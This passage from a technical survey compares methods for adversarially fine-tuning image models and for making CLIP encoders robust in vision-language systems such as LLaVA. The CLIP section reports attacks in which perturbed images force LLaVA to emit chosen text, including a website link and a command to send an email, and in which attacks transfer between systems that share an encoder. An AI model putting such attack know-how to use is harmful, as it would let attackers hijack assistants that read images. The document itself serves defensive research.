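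The table shows results for an ordinary ViT-B that they adversarially fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Peak memory | Time for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.55 GiB | 4.86 hours |
| LoRA | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.13 GiB | 7.08 hours |
| SAFT | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.58 GiB | 4.84 hours |

SAFT reduces peak memory by 15% and leaves the time per step unchanged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it saves no FLOPs, because it still computes the gradient for every parameter and then discards most of it. Selecting the parameters takes one more epoch on top of the 40, so the whole run takes slightly longer than full fine-tuning.

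LoRA takes 46% longer per step, probably because every attack step also has to go through the added matrices. This was measured with one implementation on one GPU, and the adapters in Zhao and Bagchi's tests were slightly faster than full fine-tuning, but neither result is evidence that training fewer parameters saves much time.

SAFT matches full fine-tuning less closely on other networks. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.1 points below full fine-tuning on the smaller ViT-S and 2.7 points below on a Swin transformer, though at least three points above LoRA on both. On Tiny-ImageNet, full fine-tuning reached 14.9%, SAFT 14.3% and LoRA 4.9%. FullLoRA's version reached 5.7%, far below full fine-tuning, although it had lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset.

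The selection of parameters seems to matter, though less than the control experiments suggest. Choosing 5% of the parameters by their gradients on clean images gave 25.4% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 44.4% for SAFT. But clean accuracy in that control was only 54.3%, so the network had not learned the task well even without an attack. The selection also goes out of date, as only 56% of the chosen parameters would still have been in the top 5% by the tenth epoch.

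The memory saving should grow with the size of the model. Wang and colleagues calculate, but have not measured, that with the common optimiser Adam, SAFT would save 4.5 GiB on a network of 632 million parameters and 42 GiB on one of 5.9 billion. Savings of this size could determine whether adversarial fine-tuning fits on a given GPU. All their starting models were non-robust, so it remains untested whether a robust backbone could be fine-tuned with an even smaller update.

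## Whether a robust starting point beats an ordinary one

Ordinary pre-trained models are free to download, so a robust one is worth the extra computation only if it does better than an ordinary one after the same adversarial fine-tuning.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, made an early case for ordinary models. They took networks with standard training and adversarially fine-tuned them for only ten epochs. The learning rate started low, rose for a few epochs and then fell quickly. They kept the schedule short because long adversarial training overfits, so robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images.

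On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues' network reached 51.7% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 after 486 minutes of adversarial training. They compared this with the published PGD result of 45.8% in 5,418 minutes. That is a weak baseline, since Wong and colleagues reached 50.7% in 69 minutes with a smaller network on different hardware. The 486 minutes also exclude the standard training that came first, which Jeddi and colleagues put at about 750 minutes on CIFAR-100. With that included, the whole process took about a quarter as long as adversarial training from scratch, and it takes a tenth as long only if somebody else has already trained the ordinary network.

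The ImageNet results are more informative about reusing pre-trained models. A public ResNet-50, fine-tuned for 32 hours, reached 43.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at the small budget of 2/255, compared with 45.0% for about 280 hours of adversarial training. A second ResNet-50, also pre-trained on a billion-scale collection of extra images, reached 50.5% after the same 32 hours of fine-tuning. The extra images, used only in ordinary pre-training, raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points.

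*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) can't settle the comparison because it covers only ordinary networks, three in all, fine-tuned on clean data. It reports only the lowest and highest accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. The figures also look wrong. Random noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level and should barely affect accuracy, but the ResNet-50's highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under noise was 51%, compared with 92% on unaltered images.

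### The case for a robust start

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared ordinary and robust starting points directly. They adversarially fine-tuned ordinary and robust versions of a ViT and a Swin transformer, using PGD-7 at 8/255. The robust versions had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. Hua and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's image encoder, an ordinary model trained on far more data, could replace a robust one.

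The table gives the ViT's accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. Prompts are extra trainable inputs to each layer.

| Parameters updated | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: CLIP | CIFAR-10: robust | Caltech-256: ordinary | Caltech-256: CLIP | Caltech-256: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 50.5% | 45.3% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 5.3% | 36.7% |
| Adapters | 29.1% | 28.5% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 46.5% |
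| LoRA | 47.7% | 41.0% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 45.2% |
| Bias terms | 31.2% | 32.1% | 52.9% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 47.2% |
| Prompts | 31.4% | 24.9% | 54.3% | 9.9% | 4.9% | 46.8% |
| Final layer | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

The robust starting point beat the ordinary one in all twelve comparisons with ViT and all twelve with Swin. The margin depends mostly on how much of the network is trained. When only the final layer is trained, an ordinary backbone scores near zero because its frozen features are unstable. When the whole network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the ordinary ViT came within 1.2 points of the robust one, while the gap for Swin was 7.3 points. On Caltech-256, which has about 15,000 training images, the gap was 11 to 14 points for both architectures.

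Hua and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods can't make an ordinary model robust enough. That holds when only the final layer is trained, but the LoRA results suggest a different explanation for some of the other failures. On CIFAR-10, LoRA made the ordinary ViT about as robust as full fine-tuning did, so a low-rank update is large enough to add that robustness. On Caltech-256, the same method ended close to random guessing even on unaltered images, so training seems to have failed from the start.

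### Linear probing, and a better first classifier

With a robust Swin backbone, adversarial linear probing was more robust than full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech-256 (54.5% versus 49.1%) and Stanford Dogs, but much less robust on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Bagchi later found the same pattern.

To find out where this robustness came from, Hua and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on clean images. On Caltech-256, a linear classifier trained without attacks had 47.1% robust accuracy, so training with attacks added only seven points. After full fine-tuning on clean images, robust accuracy was only 0.2%. A linear classifier therefore gets most of its robustness from the pre-trained model, while a fully fine-tuned network has to relearn it from the downstream images.

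This suggests a test that takes little compute for developers choosing between the two. If clean linear probing is nearly as accurate as clean full fine-tuning, the backbone's features already suit the task, and adversarial linear probing should do well too. Across 51 models, the correlation between these two relative scores was 0.90. That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hua and colleagues paired every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned model on the same dataset, so many of the points share a model.

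They then combined the two methods. Fine-tuning normally starts with a random final layer, whose early errors push the backbone's features in arbitrary directions. Their method, robust linear initialisation, first trains the final layer adversarially with the backbone frozen, then adversarially fine-tunes as usual. The table shows results for full fine-tuning of Swin under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Dataset | Random final layer | Adversarial linear probing only | Robust linear initialisation |
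|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 37.3% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 49.1% | 54.5% | 55.4% |
| Birds | 31.6% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.8% | 45.5% | 45.6% |

The method raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.9, averaged over full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and bias tuning. For full fine-tuning alone, the average robust gain was 6.2 points, but it falls to 2.6 without the Stanford Dogs dataset.

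On Stanford Dogs, the second stage changed almost nothing. The final network had the same clean accuracy as the linear probe, 91.55%, and the same accuracy under AutoAttack at both 4/255 and 8/255. Hua and colleagues keep the epoch that does best on held-out images, so they probably kept a network that had hardly changed from the probe. The gain on this dataset therefore comes from not fine-tuning. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget used in pre-training, the probe beat adapters trained from a random final layer, 73.5% to 68.5%, but at 8/255 it fell behind them, 30.9% to 36.3%.

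The extra stage takes almost as much computation as another full fine-tuning run of the same length. Training the first classifier on clean images avoids most of that extra computation. On Caltech-256, this version reached 52.9% and kept more than half of the improvement, but on CIFAR-10 it gained only 0.2 points over a random start.

### A benchmark of 1,440 configurations

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers far more backbones and is less favourable to robust pre-training. It tests 40 pre-trained backbones, of 5 to 90 million parameters, with two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES) and three fine-tuning protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. The six datasets are small, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, and bring the total to 1,440 configurations.

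All training used ten-step attacks under the l-infinity norm at 4/255. Accuracy was then measured on five kinds of test image: unaltered, attacked under the l-infinity, l2 or l1 norm, and altered by common corruptions such as blur or snow. Each combination of backbone and loss has 30 accuracies per protocol. The benchmark's sum score adds these up, for a maximum of 30. Its Borda score ranks the 80 combinations on each of the 30 tests and awards points for rank, so a combination scores well by ranking high consistently, regardless of the size of its lead.

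Robust backbones took the first three places by Borda score with 5 epochs of training and with linear probing. With 50 epochs, the best robust backbone came ninth, and first place went to an ordinary ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the standard ImageNet-1k.

Dividing the sum scores by 30 gives average accuracies, which are easier to interpret. The last two columns compare each robust backbone with the ordinary one of the same architecture, also trained on ImageNet-1k. Five architectures and two losses make ten pairs.

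| Protocol | Best robust backbone | Best ordinary backbone | Pairs won by robust, Borda score | Pairs won by robust, sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 55.4% | 66.0% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 25.8% | 24.2% | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 30.4% | 27.0% | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the paper's tables, the best 50-epoch score is 19.79, which is 2.6 times the best 5-epoch score (7.73) and 2.2 times the best linear-probing score (9.13). The paper's text describes it as 61% and 53% higher, but those percentages are roughly how far the other two scores fall below it.

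The robust backbones won where every model did badly. An average of 26% or 30%, even with unaltered images included, is too low for most uses. The 5-epoch protocol also allows less training than its name suggests. With a batch size of 1,042, five epochs amount to about five weight updates on the smallest dataset and about 35 on the largest.

The Borda score also becomes misleading at such low accuracies. Random guessing would give a sum score of about 0.55 on these datasets, yet EfficientNet-B0, a small ordinary network, ranked tenth of 80 by Borda score with a sum score of 0.54 under linear probing and TRADES. Presumably, strong attacks reduce many better classifiers to zero accuracy, while a network that ignores the image scores above zero. Robust backbones also come first by sum score in both constrained protocols, but ordinary ones come second.

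### What the ninth place shows

The benchmark's 50-epoch ranking doesn't show that robust pre-training is wasted when a developer has the resources for proper fine-tuning, because the benchmark can't separate the effect of robust pre-training from that of the amount of data. Only five of its 40 backbones were robust, and all five had their adversarial training on ImageNet-1k. The eight combinations ranked above the best robust one all used backbones trained on larger collections: ImageNet-22k, a 12,000-class version of it, or billions of captioned web images.

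With equal pre-training data, robust and ordinary backbones perform about equally well. The best robust combination, a ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, had a sum score of 16.63, and the ordinary ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1k came just behind it in tenth place with 16.42. Over all ten pairs, the robust backbones' average accuracy was higher by less than one point. The gap was much larger for some architectures. A robust DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, beat its ordinary counterpart by 21 points with TRADES, while a robust ViT-B scored 11 points lower than its counterpart.

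The benchmark doesn't include a ConvNeXt-B adversarially trained on ImageNet-22k, which would be the natural comparison for its best-performing model. AdvXL combined adversarial training with web-scale data, but its largest networks have about ten times as many parameters as the largest in the benchmark.

The benchmark's claim about size has a similar weakness. Moving from medium to large backbones raised the average Borda score by 12% for robust pre-training and by 43% for supervised pre-training, which the researchers read as a possible sign of limited returns from robust pre-training at scale. But the medium robust group consists of a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-T and a DeiT-S, while the large one consists of a ConvNeXt-B and the disappointing ViT-B. Within the ConvNeXt family, on ImageNet-1k, robust backbones gained more from the increase in size (32%) than ordinary ones did (13%). Two sizes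 of one architecture are weak evidence either way, but they give no reason to think that robust pre-training stops helping in larger models.

The paper also advises fine-tuning a robust backbone with a different loss from the one used in pre-training. All five robust backbones were pre-trained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES. TRADES also did better on ordinary backbones and took all top ten places, so the advantage may come from TRADES itself rather than from switching.

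### Why ordinary models start late

Ngnawé and colleagues found that one reason ordinary backbones do so badly in short adversarial fine-tuning runs is that their accuracy starts to rise late. In standard fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. When they fine-tuned an ordinary Swin transformer for 50 epochs against attacks at 4/255, accuracy stayed below 5% at first. It began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of aircraft models that look much alike. Allowing larger perturbations made the delay longer, and longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

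For about the first 20 epochs on Stanford Cars, the loss on attacked images hardly fell and was nearly the same as the loss on unaltered images. Both losses were high, so the network's output probably depended little on the image. The delay may occur because full-strength attacks wipe out the features that an ordinary backbone relies on, leaving the new classifier nothing stable to learn from. A robust backbone has features that survive the attack, so learning can begin at once.

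Their remedy, epsilon scheduling, raises the perturbation budget gradually. If ε is the final budget, the budget at epoch t is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \epsilon\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \epsilon & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains on clean images for 12 epochs, on steadily stronger attacks for the next 25, and at the full attack budget for the last 13. The attacks had seven steps, so skipping them for the first 12 epochs would also cut the run's total computation by about 20%.

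The next table shows how the choice of T₁ and T₂ affects the ordinary Swin transformer on Stanford Cars at 4/255.

| Clean epochs (T₁) | Full budget from epoch (T₂) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

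Raising the attack budget gradually matters most. When the budget jumped from zero to its full value at epoch 12, the performance of a network that had already learned the task collapsed and never recovered. Raising the budget too late leaves the network little time to become robust. Ngnawé and colleagues used epochs 12 and 37 in all their main comparisons, which they chose based on the delays measured on FGVC-Aircraft. Based on the table, a somewhat earlier rise would probably have given more robustness on Stanford Cars.

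The tests covered six ordinary backbones and five datasets. At a perturbation size of 4/255, scheduling raised average clean accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft from 6% to 69% and average robust accuracy from 3% to 30%. On Caltech-256, an easier task, average clean accuracy rose from 65% to 81% and average robust accuracy from 43% to 49%. Clean accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, and robust accuracy improved in 21. Most of the robust accuracy figures come from a ten-step attack with an automatic step size. Where AutoAttack was also used, it lowered the robust accuracy of the Swin trained with scheduling by only about a point.

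The fixed-budget results might have been better with a different hyperparameter search. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for each case in a 30-minute search that stops weak runs early. That search could discard good settings when training shows no progress until epoch 25.

### Scheduled ordinary models against robust ones

Scheduling makes the comparison with robust backbones fairer. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255 for different versions of ConvNeXt-B. The ordinary version was trained on ImageNet-22k, the CLIP version on about two billion captioned images, and the robust version only on ImageNet-1k.

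| Dataset | Ordinary, fixed budget | Ordinary, scheduled | CLIP, scheduled | Robust, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 81.7% / 50.7% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 83.3% / 61.5% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 85.2% / 67.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 69.6% / 43.2% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |

The ordinary backbone caught up in clean accuracy but stayed 6 to 24 points behind in robust accuracy, despite its larger pre-training set. The gaps widened to 26 to 31 points on FGVC-Aircraft and Stanford Cars for the ViT and the ResNet-50, whose ordinary and robust versions were both pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k. Scheduling doesn't help a robust backbone in the same way. It raised the robust ConvNeXt's clean accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft by two points but cut its robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%, presumably because the clean epochs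 erased some of the backbone's existing robustness.

CLIP on Stanford Cars is the exception. The CLIP ConvNeXt reached only 1.6% robust accuracy with a fixed budget, but with the schedule it reached 74.1% and beat the robust backbone by almost six points. CLIP's web training images probably included many cars captioned with their model names.

Hua and colleagues used a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 throughout, which accounts for most of CLIP's apparent inferiority on Caltech-256. Ngnawé and colleagues scheduled the budget instead and raised a CLIP ViT's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 7.3% to 33.7%, close to the 36.7% that Hua and colleagues' robust ViT reached after full fine-tuning.

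### Fine-tuning budget, data and backbone

The length of fine-tuning explains much of the disagreement. An ordinary backbone that needs 10 to 30 epochs to begin learning can't match a robust one in a 5-epoch run, but 50 epochs of full fine-tuning give it time to replace its fragile features. If most of its parameters are frozen, it may never begin learning. Kumano's proof that standard pre-training can't reach the best possible robustness covers the extreme case, in which no parameters change.

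The choice of loss may matter for the same reason. TRADES includes the ordinary loss on unaltered images, so a network can start learning the task even while it still misclassifies the attacked ones. That would help explain why ordinary backbones did so well without a schedule in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, although nobody has measured the delay under TRADES.

The two later studies also measure performance differently. The benchmark's score gives two fifths of its weight to unaltered and corrupted images, on which ordinary backbones tend to do well. Ngnawé and colleagues calculate robust accuracy with every image attacked at the full budget. When they average accuracy over all budgets from zero to 4/255, the robust ConvNeXt's lead over the scheduled ordinary one falls to three points on Stanford Cars and disappears on Caltech-256 (77.0% and 77.2%).

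Ordinary backbones also have an advantage in data. Training without attacks takes far less computation per image, so the available ordinary models are usually pre-trained on more images. Whether that outweighs a robust start depends on how well the extra images match the task, as the difference between the results on cars and aircraft shows. None of these studies trained robust and ordinary backbones on the same large dataset, which would separate the effect of robust training from that of extra data.

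The choice of individual backbone can matter more than whether it is robust or ordinary, so a developer with time for 50 epochs should try at least one of each, gradually increasing the perturbation budget when training the ordinary one. A robust backbone is the better first choice for short runs, small updates or attackers expected to use the full perturbation budget. Training a new robust backbone is harder to justify, because only its gains over a free ordinary model, added up across tasks, count towards justifying the computation.

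## Robust image encoders shared by vision-language systems

A robust backbone saves enough computation to offset its own training soonest when many systems use it without further training. CLIP's image encoder comes close to this case.

CLIP pairs a text encoder ψ, the part that AdvXL used, with an image encoder φ. OpenAI trained the two on 400 million captioned pictures so that the vectors of matching pairs lie close together. To sort pictures into classes, a program writes a sentence tₖ for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

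$$\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

This is zero-shot classification, so called because a new task needs a new list of sentences but no training.

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two chat models that read images, connect the same image encoder to different language models. Their makers kept the encoder frozen while training other parts, so a developer can swap in another encoder if it produces nearly the same vectors for the same images.

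Systems that share an image encoder also share its weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered photographs by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same photographs to LLaVA. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from about 115 to 25.5. Photographs altered to attack LLaVAMADE OpenFlamingo's score fall from about 80 to 8.3. An attacker who knows which public encoder a system uses may not need access to the system itself.

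### TeCoA and FARE

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed the first method for making CLIP's encoder robust, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). It adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder on labelled pictures, with sentences as the classes. For a picture x with label y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

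They report an average gain in robust accuracy of more than 31 points over ordinary CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this loss. It involves only the sentences for the training classes, so the encoder may distort the features of other images. Cosine similarity also does not depend on a vector's length, so training can stretch or shrink the features without raising the loss. This is harmless for zero-shot classification, but it can affect LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use the vectors without normalising them.

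Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

The unaltered picture is itself one of the permitted choices of z, so a small loss means that the new encoder agrees with the old one on clean pictures too. If the loss on a picture is ℓ, then φ(x) and every attacked φ(z) lie within √ℓ of the original vector, and an attack can move the new features by at most 2√ℓ. This limits the feature movement in Nern and colleagues' bound. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity with any text changes by at most

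$$\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2,$$

so zero-shot classification survives if the features barely move. Unlike Shafahi and colleagues' forgetting penalty, this loss covers attacked pictures, so it can make an ordinary encoder robust.

On ImageNet, after training at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original features on clean pictures was 293 with the TeCoA loss and 48 with the FARE loss. Under attack, TeCoA's distance rose only to 335, so most of it was already present on clean pictures. FARE's distance under attack was 82, and ordinary CLIP's was 904.

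The theory doesn't quite cover chat models such as LLaVA. FARE's loss uses a single summary vector for each picture, whereas LLaVA reads a vector for every patch, taken from the layer before the last, so the evidence that FARE's encoder works in LLaVA is empirical. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including the other vectors in the loss took more computation without improving results.

Fine-tuning took two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack and reportedly used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. That figure is plausible because two epochs cover 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion that CLIP processed, and the attack multiplies the computation per image by about ten.

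### Results without downstream training

The next table gives Schlarmann and colleagues' zero-shot results. The attacker knew the image encoder and the class sentences, and used the first two attacks in AutoAttack. Neither method used the 13 other datasets for training.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean / 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
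| Ordinary CLIP | 74.9% / 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% / 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% / 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% / 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% / 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is better on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on. Elsewhere, FARE loses 6 to 12 points of clean accuracy and TeCoA loses 13 to 19, though the losses vary by dataset. On Stanford Cars, clean accuracy falls from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE at 4/255 and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On satellite photographs, it falls from 62.6% to about 20% with both.

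FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes from one dataset, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE scored 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% with one, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. Without that dataset, both methods average about 31% at 4/255, but FARE has higher clean accuracy.

To test the chat model LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only its image encoder. This time the attacker could use gradients through the whole system, including the language model. COCO is a captioning test scored by CIDEr, and VQAv2 is a set of questions about pictures.

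| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean / 2/255 / 4/255 | VQAv2, clean / 2/255 / 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 2.9% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 41.0% / 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.7% / 34.9% / 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 40.7% / 30.5% |

With FARE at 4/255, LLaVA loses about a tenth of its clean performance and keeps roughly 40% of its score under the full attack. It still gets many attacked pictures wrong, but making it produce a chosen sentence is much harder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force six exact outputs, including a link to a website and a command to send an email, on 25 pictures each. The attack succeeded every time against the ordinary encoder at 2/255, but never at 4/255 against either encoder trained at that budget. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. With only 500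 steps at 2/255, the attack failed 41% of the time even against the ordinary encoder, so a short attack would have overstated its robustness.

### Sim-CLIP and the strength of the attack

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaces FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. It trains a single encoder to map a clean image and its attacked version to vectors that point the same way. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would minimize this loss. To prevent that, Sim-CLIP averages two versions of the loss, each treating a different one of the two vectors as a constant. In the published formula, though, the gradient of this average is half that of the plain cosine loss, so the change should not affect the direction of training. The loss also does not compare the vectors with the original encoder's output, and it does not depend on their length. Sim-CLIP probably stays compatible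 with LLaVA because the fine-tuning is short, again lasting two epochs.

Hossain and Imteaj report better results with Sim-CLIP than with FARE, both on clean inputs and when the whole system is attacked. With encoders trained at 4/255 and an attack of the same size, LLaVA scored 90.3 on COCO with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. But Schlarmann and colleagues had measured 40.9 for FARE in the same setting, so Hossain and Imteaj's attack was probably much weaker. The choice of attack can make that much difference. On OpenFlamingo with FARE, an earlier single attack left a score of 55.6, and Schlarmann and colleagues' sequence of attacks cut it to 21.7 in about an eighth of the time.

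*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) tested both encoders with an attack sequence like Schlarmann and colleagues'. On COCO at 4/255, Sim-CLIP scored 34.6 and FARE 35.1, while Sim-CLIP's clean score was ten points lower than FARE's. Sim-CLIP did slightly better on question answering under attack, averaging 25% accuracy across three datasets compared with FARE's 22%.

Papers also use different training settings for TeCoA. The original version used ten epochs with a two-step attack at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used two epochs with a ten-step attack, for the same total number of attack steps, and a different optimiser. On a smaller CLIP model, the newer settings raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3% on clean images and from 35.8% to 53.2% under attack, but didn't change robustness on other datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the newer settings for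 its TeCoA baseline, but some later papers don't.

### Large-scale adversarial pre-training

Short fine-tuning on ImageNet can add only limited robustness before it worsens CLIP's performance on other images. Malik and colleagues instead used the two largest AdvXL networks, which had already been adversarially trained on web-scale data. To test whether such features suit a language model, they fitted a linear map from each robust network's features to CLIP's and attacked the resulting zero-shot classifier at 1/255. The AdvXL networks kept 40% to 85% accuracy across six datasets, while robust networks trained only on ImageNet stayed below 60% on all of them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same gap between the two groups and notes that the smaller networks never trained on images paired with text.

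Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model on top of the AdvXL networks in the usual way, without attacks. When they attacked the whole system at 4/255, the larger version scored 76.6 on COCO, more than twice FARE's 35.1. Its clean score was 110.4, compared with 117.3 for FARE and 126.5 for ordinary CLIP. The clean loss was proportionally larger on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures. Accuracy there was 24.3%, compared with 33.4% for FARE and 44.1% for ordinary CLIP. This may be because AdvXL's last stage trains on ImageNet's classes, where reading is rarely useful.

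Giving LLaVA an ordinary encoder alongside the robust one raised its clean COCO score to 125.9. But its score under a lighter attack at 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker could attack the model through the ordinary encoder.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP, a CLIP model whose image encoder was trained against attacks from the start. They had already trained its text encoder on clean data and frozen it. Like AdvXL, they began with small images: 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels with PGD-2, then 512 million at 224 pixels with PGD-3, and 128 million at 336 pixels with PGD-4. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. Going by network size, number of patches and passes per step, this is roughly as much computation as the ordinary training of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, and more than 500 times as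 much as FARE.

ΔCLIP was far more robust than TeCoA and FARE in zero-shot tests at 4/255 with only the encoder under attack. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet, which it had not trained on, was 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. On Stanford Cars it reached 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8%, about two points below that of an ordinary CLIP that also takes 336-pixel images. Web data did not help everywhere, since ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on satellite photographs was only 5.0%.

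Wang and colleagues also trained LLaVA on top of ΔCLIP, once in the ordinary way and once with attacks during LLaVA training as well. The attacks in the table are on the whole system.

| LLaVA's encoder and training | COCO, clean / 4/255 / 8/255 | VQAv2, clean / 4/255 / 8/255 | TextVQA, clean / 4/255 / 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5% / 0.3% / 0.0% | 37.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
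| FARE, 4/255 | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4% / 30.5% / 20.7% | 26.2% / 10.2% / 4.2% |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary LLaVA training | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8% / 59.6% / 41.1% | 42.7% / 29.8% / 17.7% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial LLaVA training at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5% / 61.0% / 52.4% | 38.2% / 32.4% / 22.5% |

ΔCLIP's apparent gain in clean accuracy here may come from its larger network and larger input images. Compared with an ordinary encoder at 336 pixels, it scores only about one point lower on VQAv2 (75.9% versus 76.6%) and TextVQA (45.1% versus 46.1%). Adversarially training LLaVA helps mainly against perturbations of 8/255 and lowers clean scores. When Wang and colleagues tried this with an ordinary CLIP encoder, training failed completely, so the method needed the robust encoder.

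Wang and colleagues describe their models as drop-in replacements for CLIP and LLaVA. This is fair for a zero-shot classifier if the developer also uses ΔCLIP's text encoder. It is not true for a chat model built on OpenAI's CLIP, because ΔCLIP was not trained to match the vectors that the chat model was trained on. The developer has to retrain the connecting layer and language model, or switch to Wang and colleagues' own LLaVA. Only encoders made by short fine-tuning have been put into finished chat models without further training, and they are much less robust.

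### Transferring robustness between CLIP models

A smaller model can often learn robustness by imitating a robust teacher, but training a robust CLIP for this takes a lot of computation. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) instead use an ordinary CLIP with a different architecture as the teacher. They noticed that images altered to fool one CLIP often don't fool another. This is consistent with the attacks that transferred between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, because those two systems share an encoder.

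Their method makes an attacked picture z against the student T, and trains the student to match the predictions of the frozen teacher P on the same picture, by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(z)\,\|\,P(z)\big).$$

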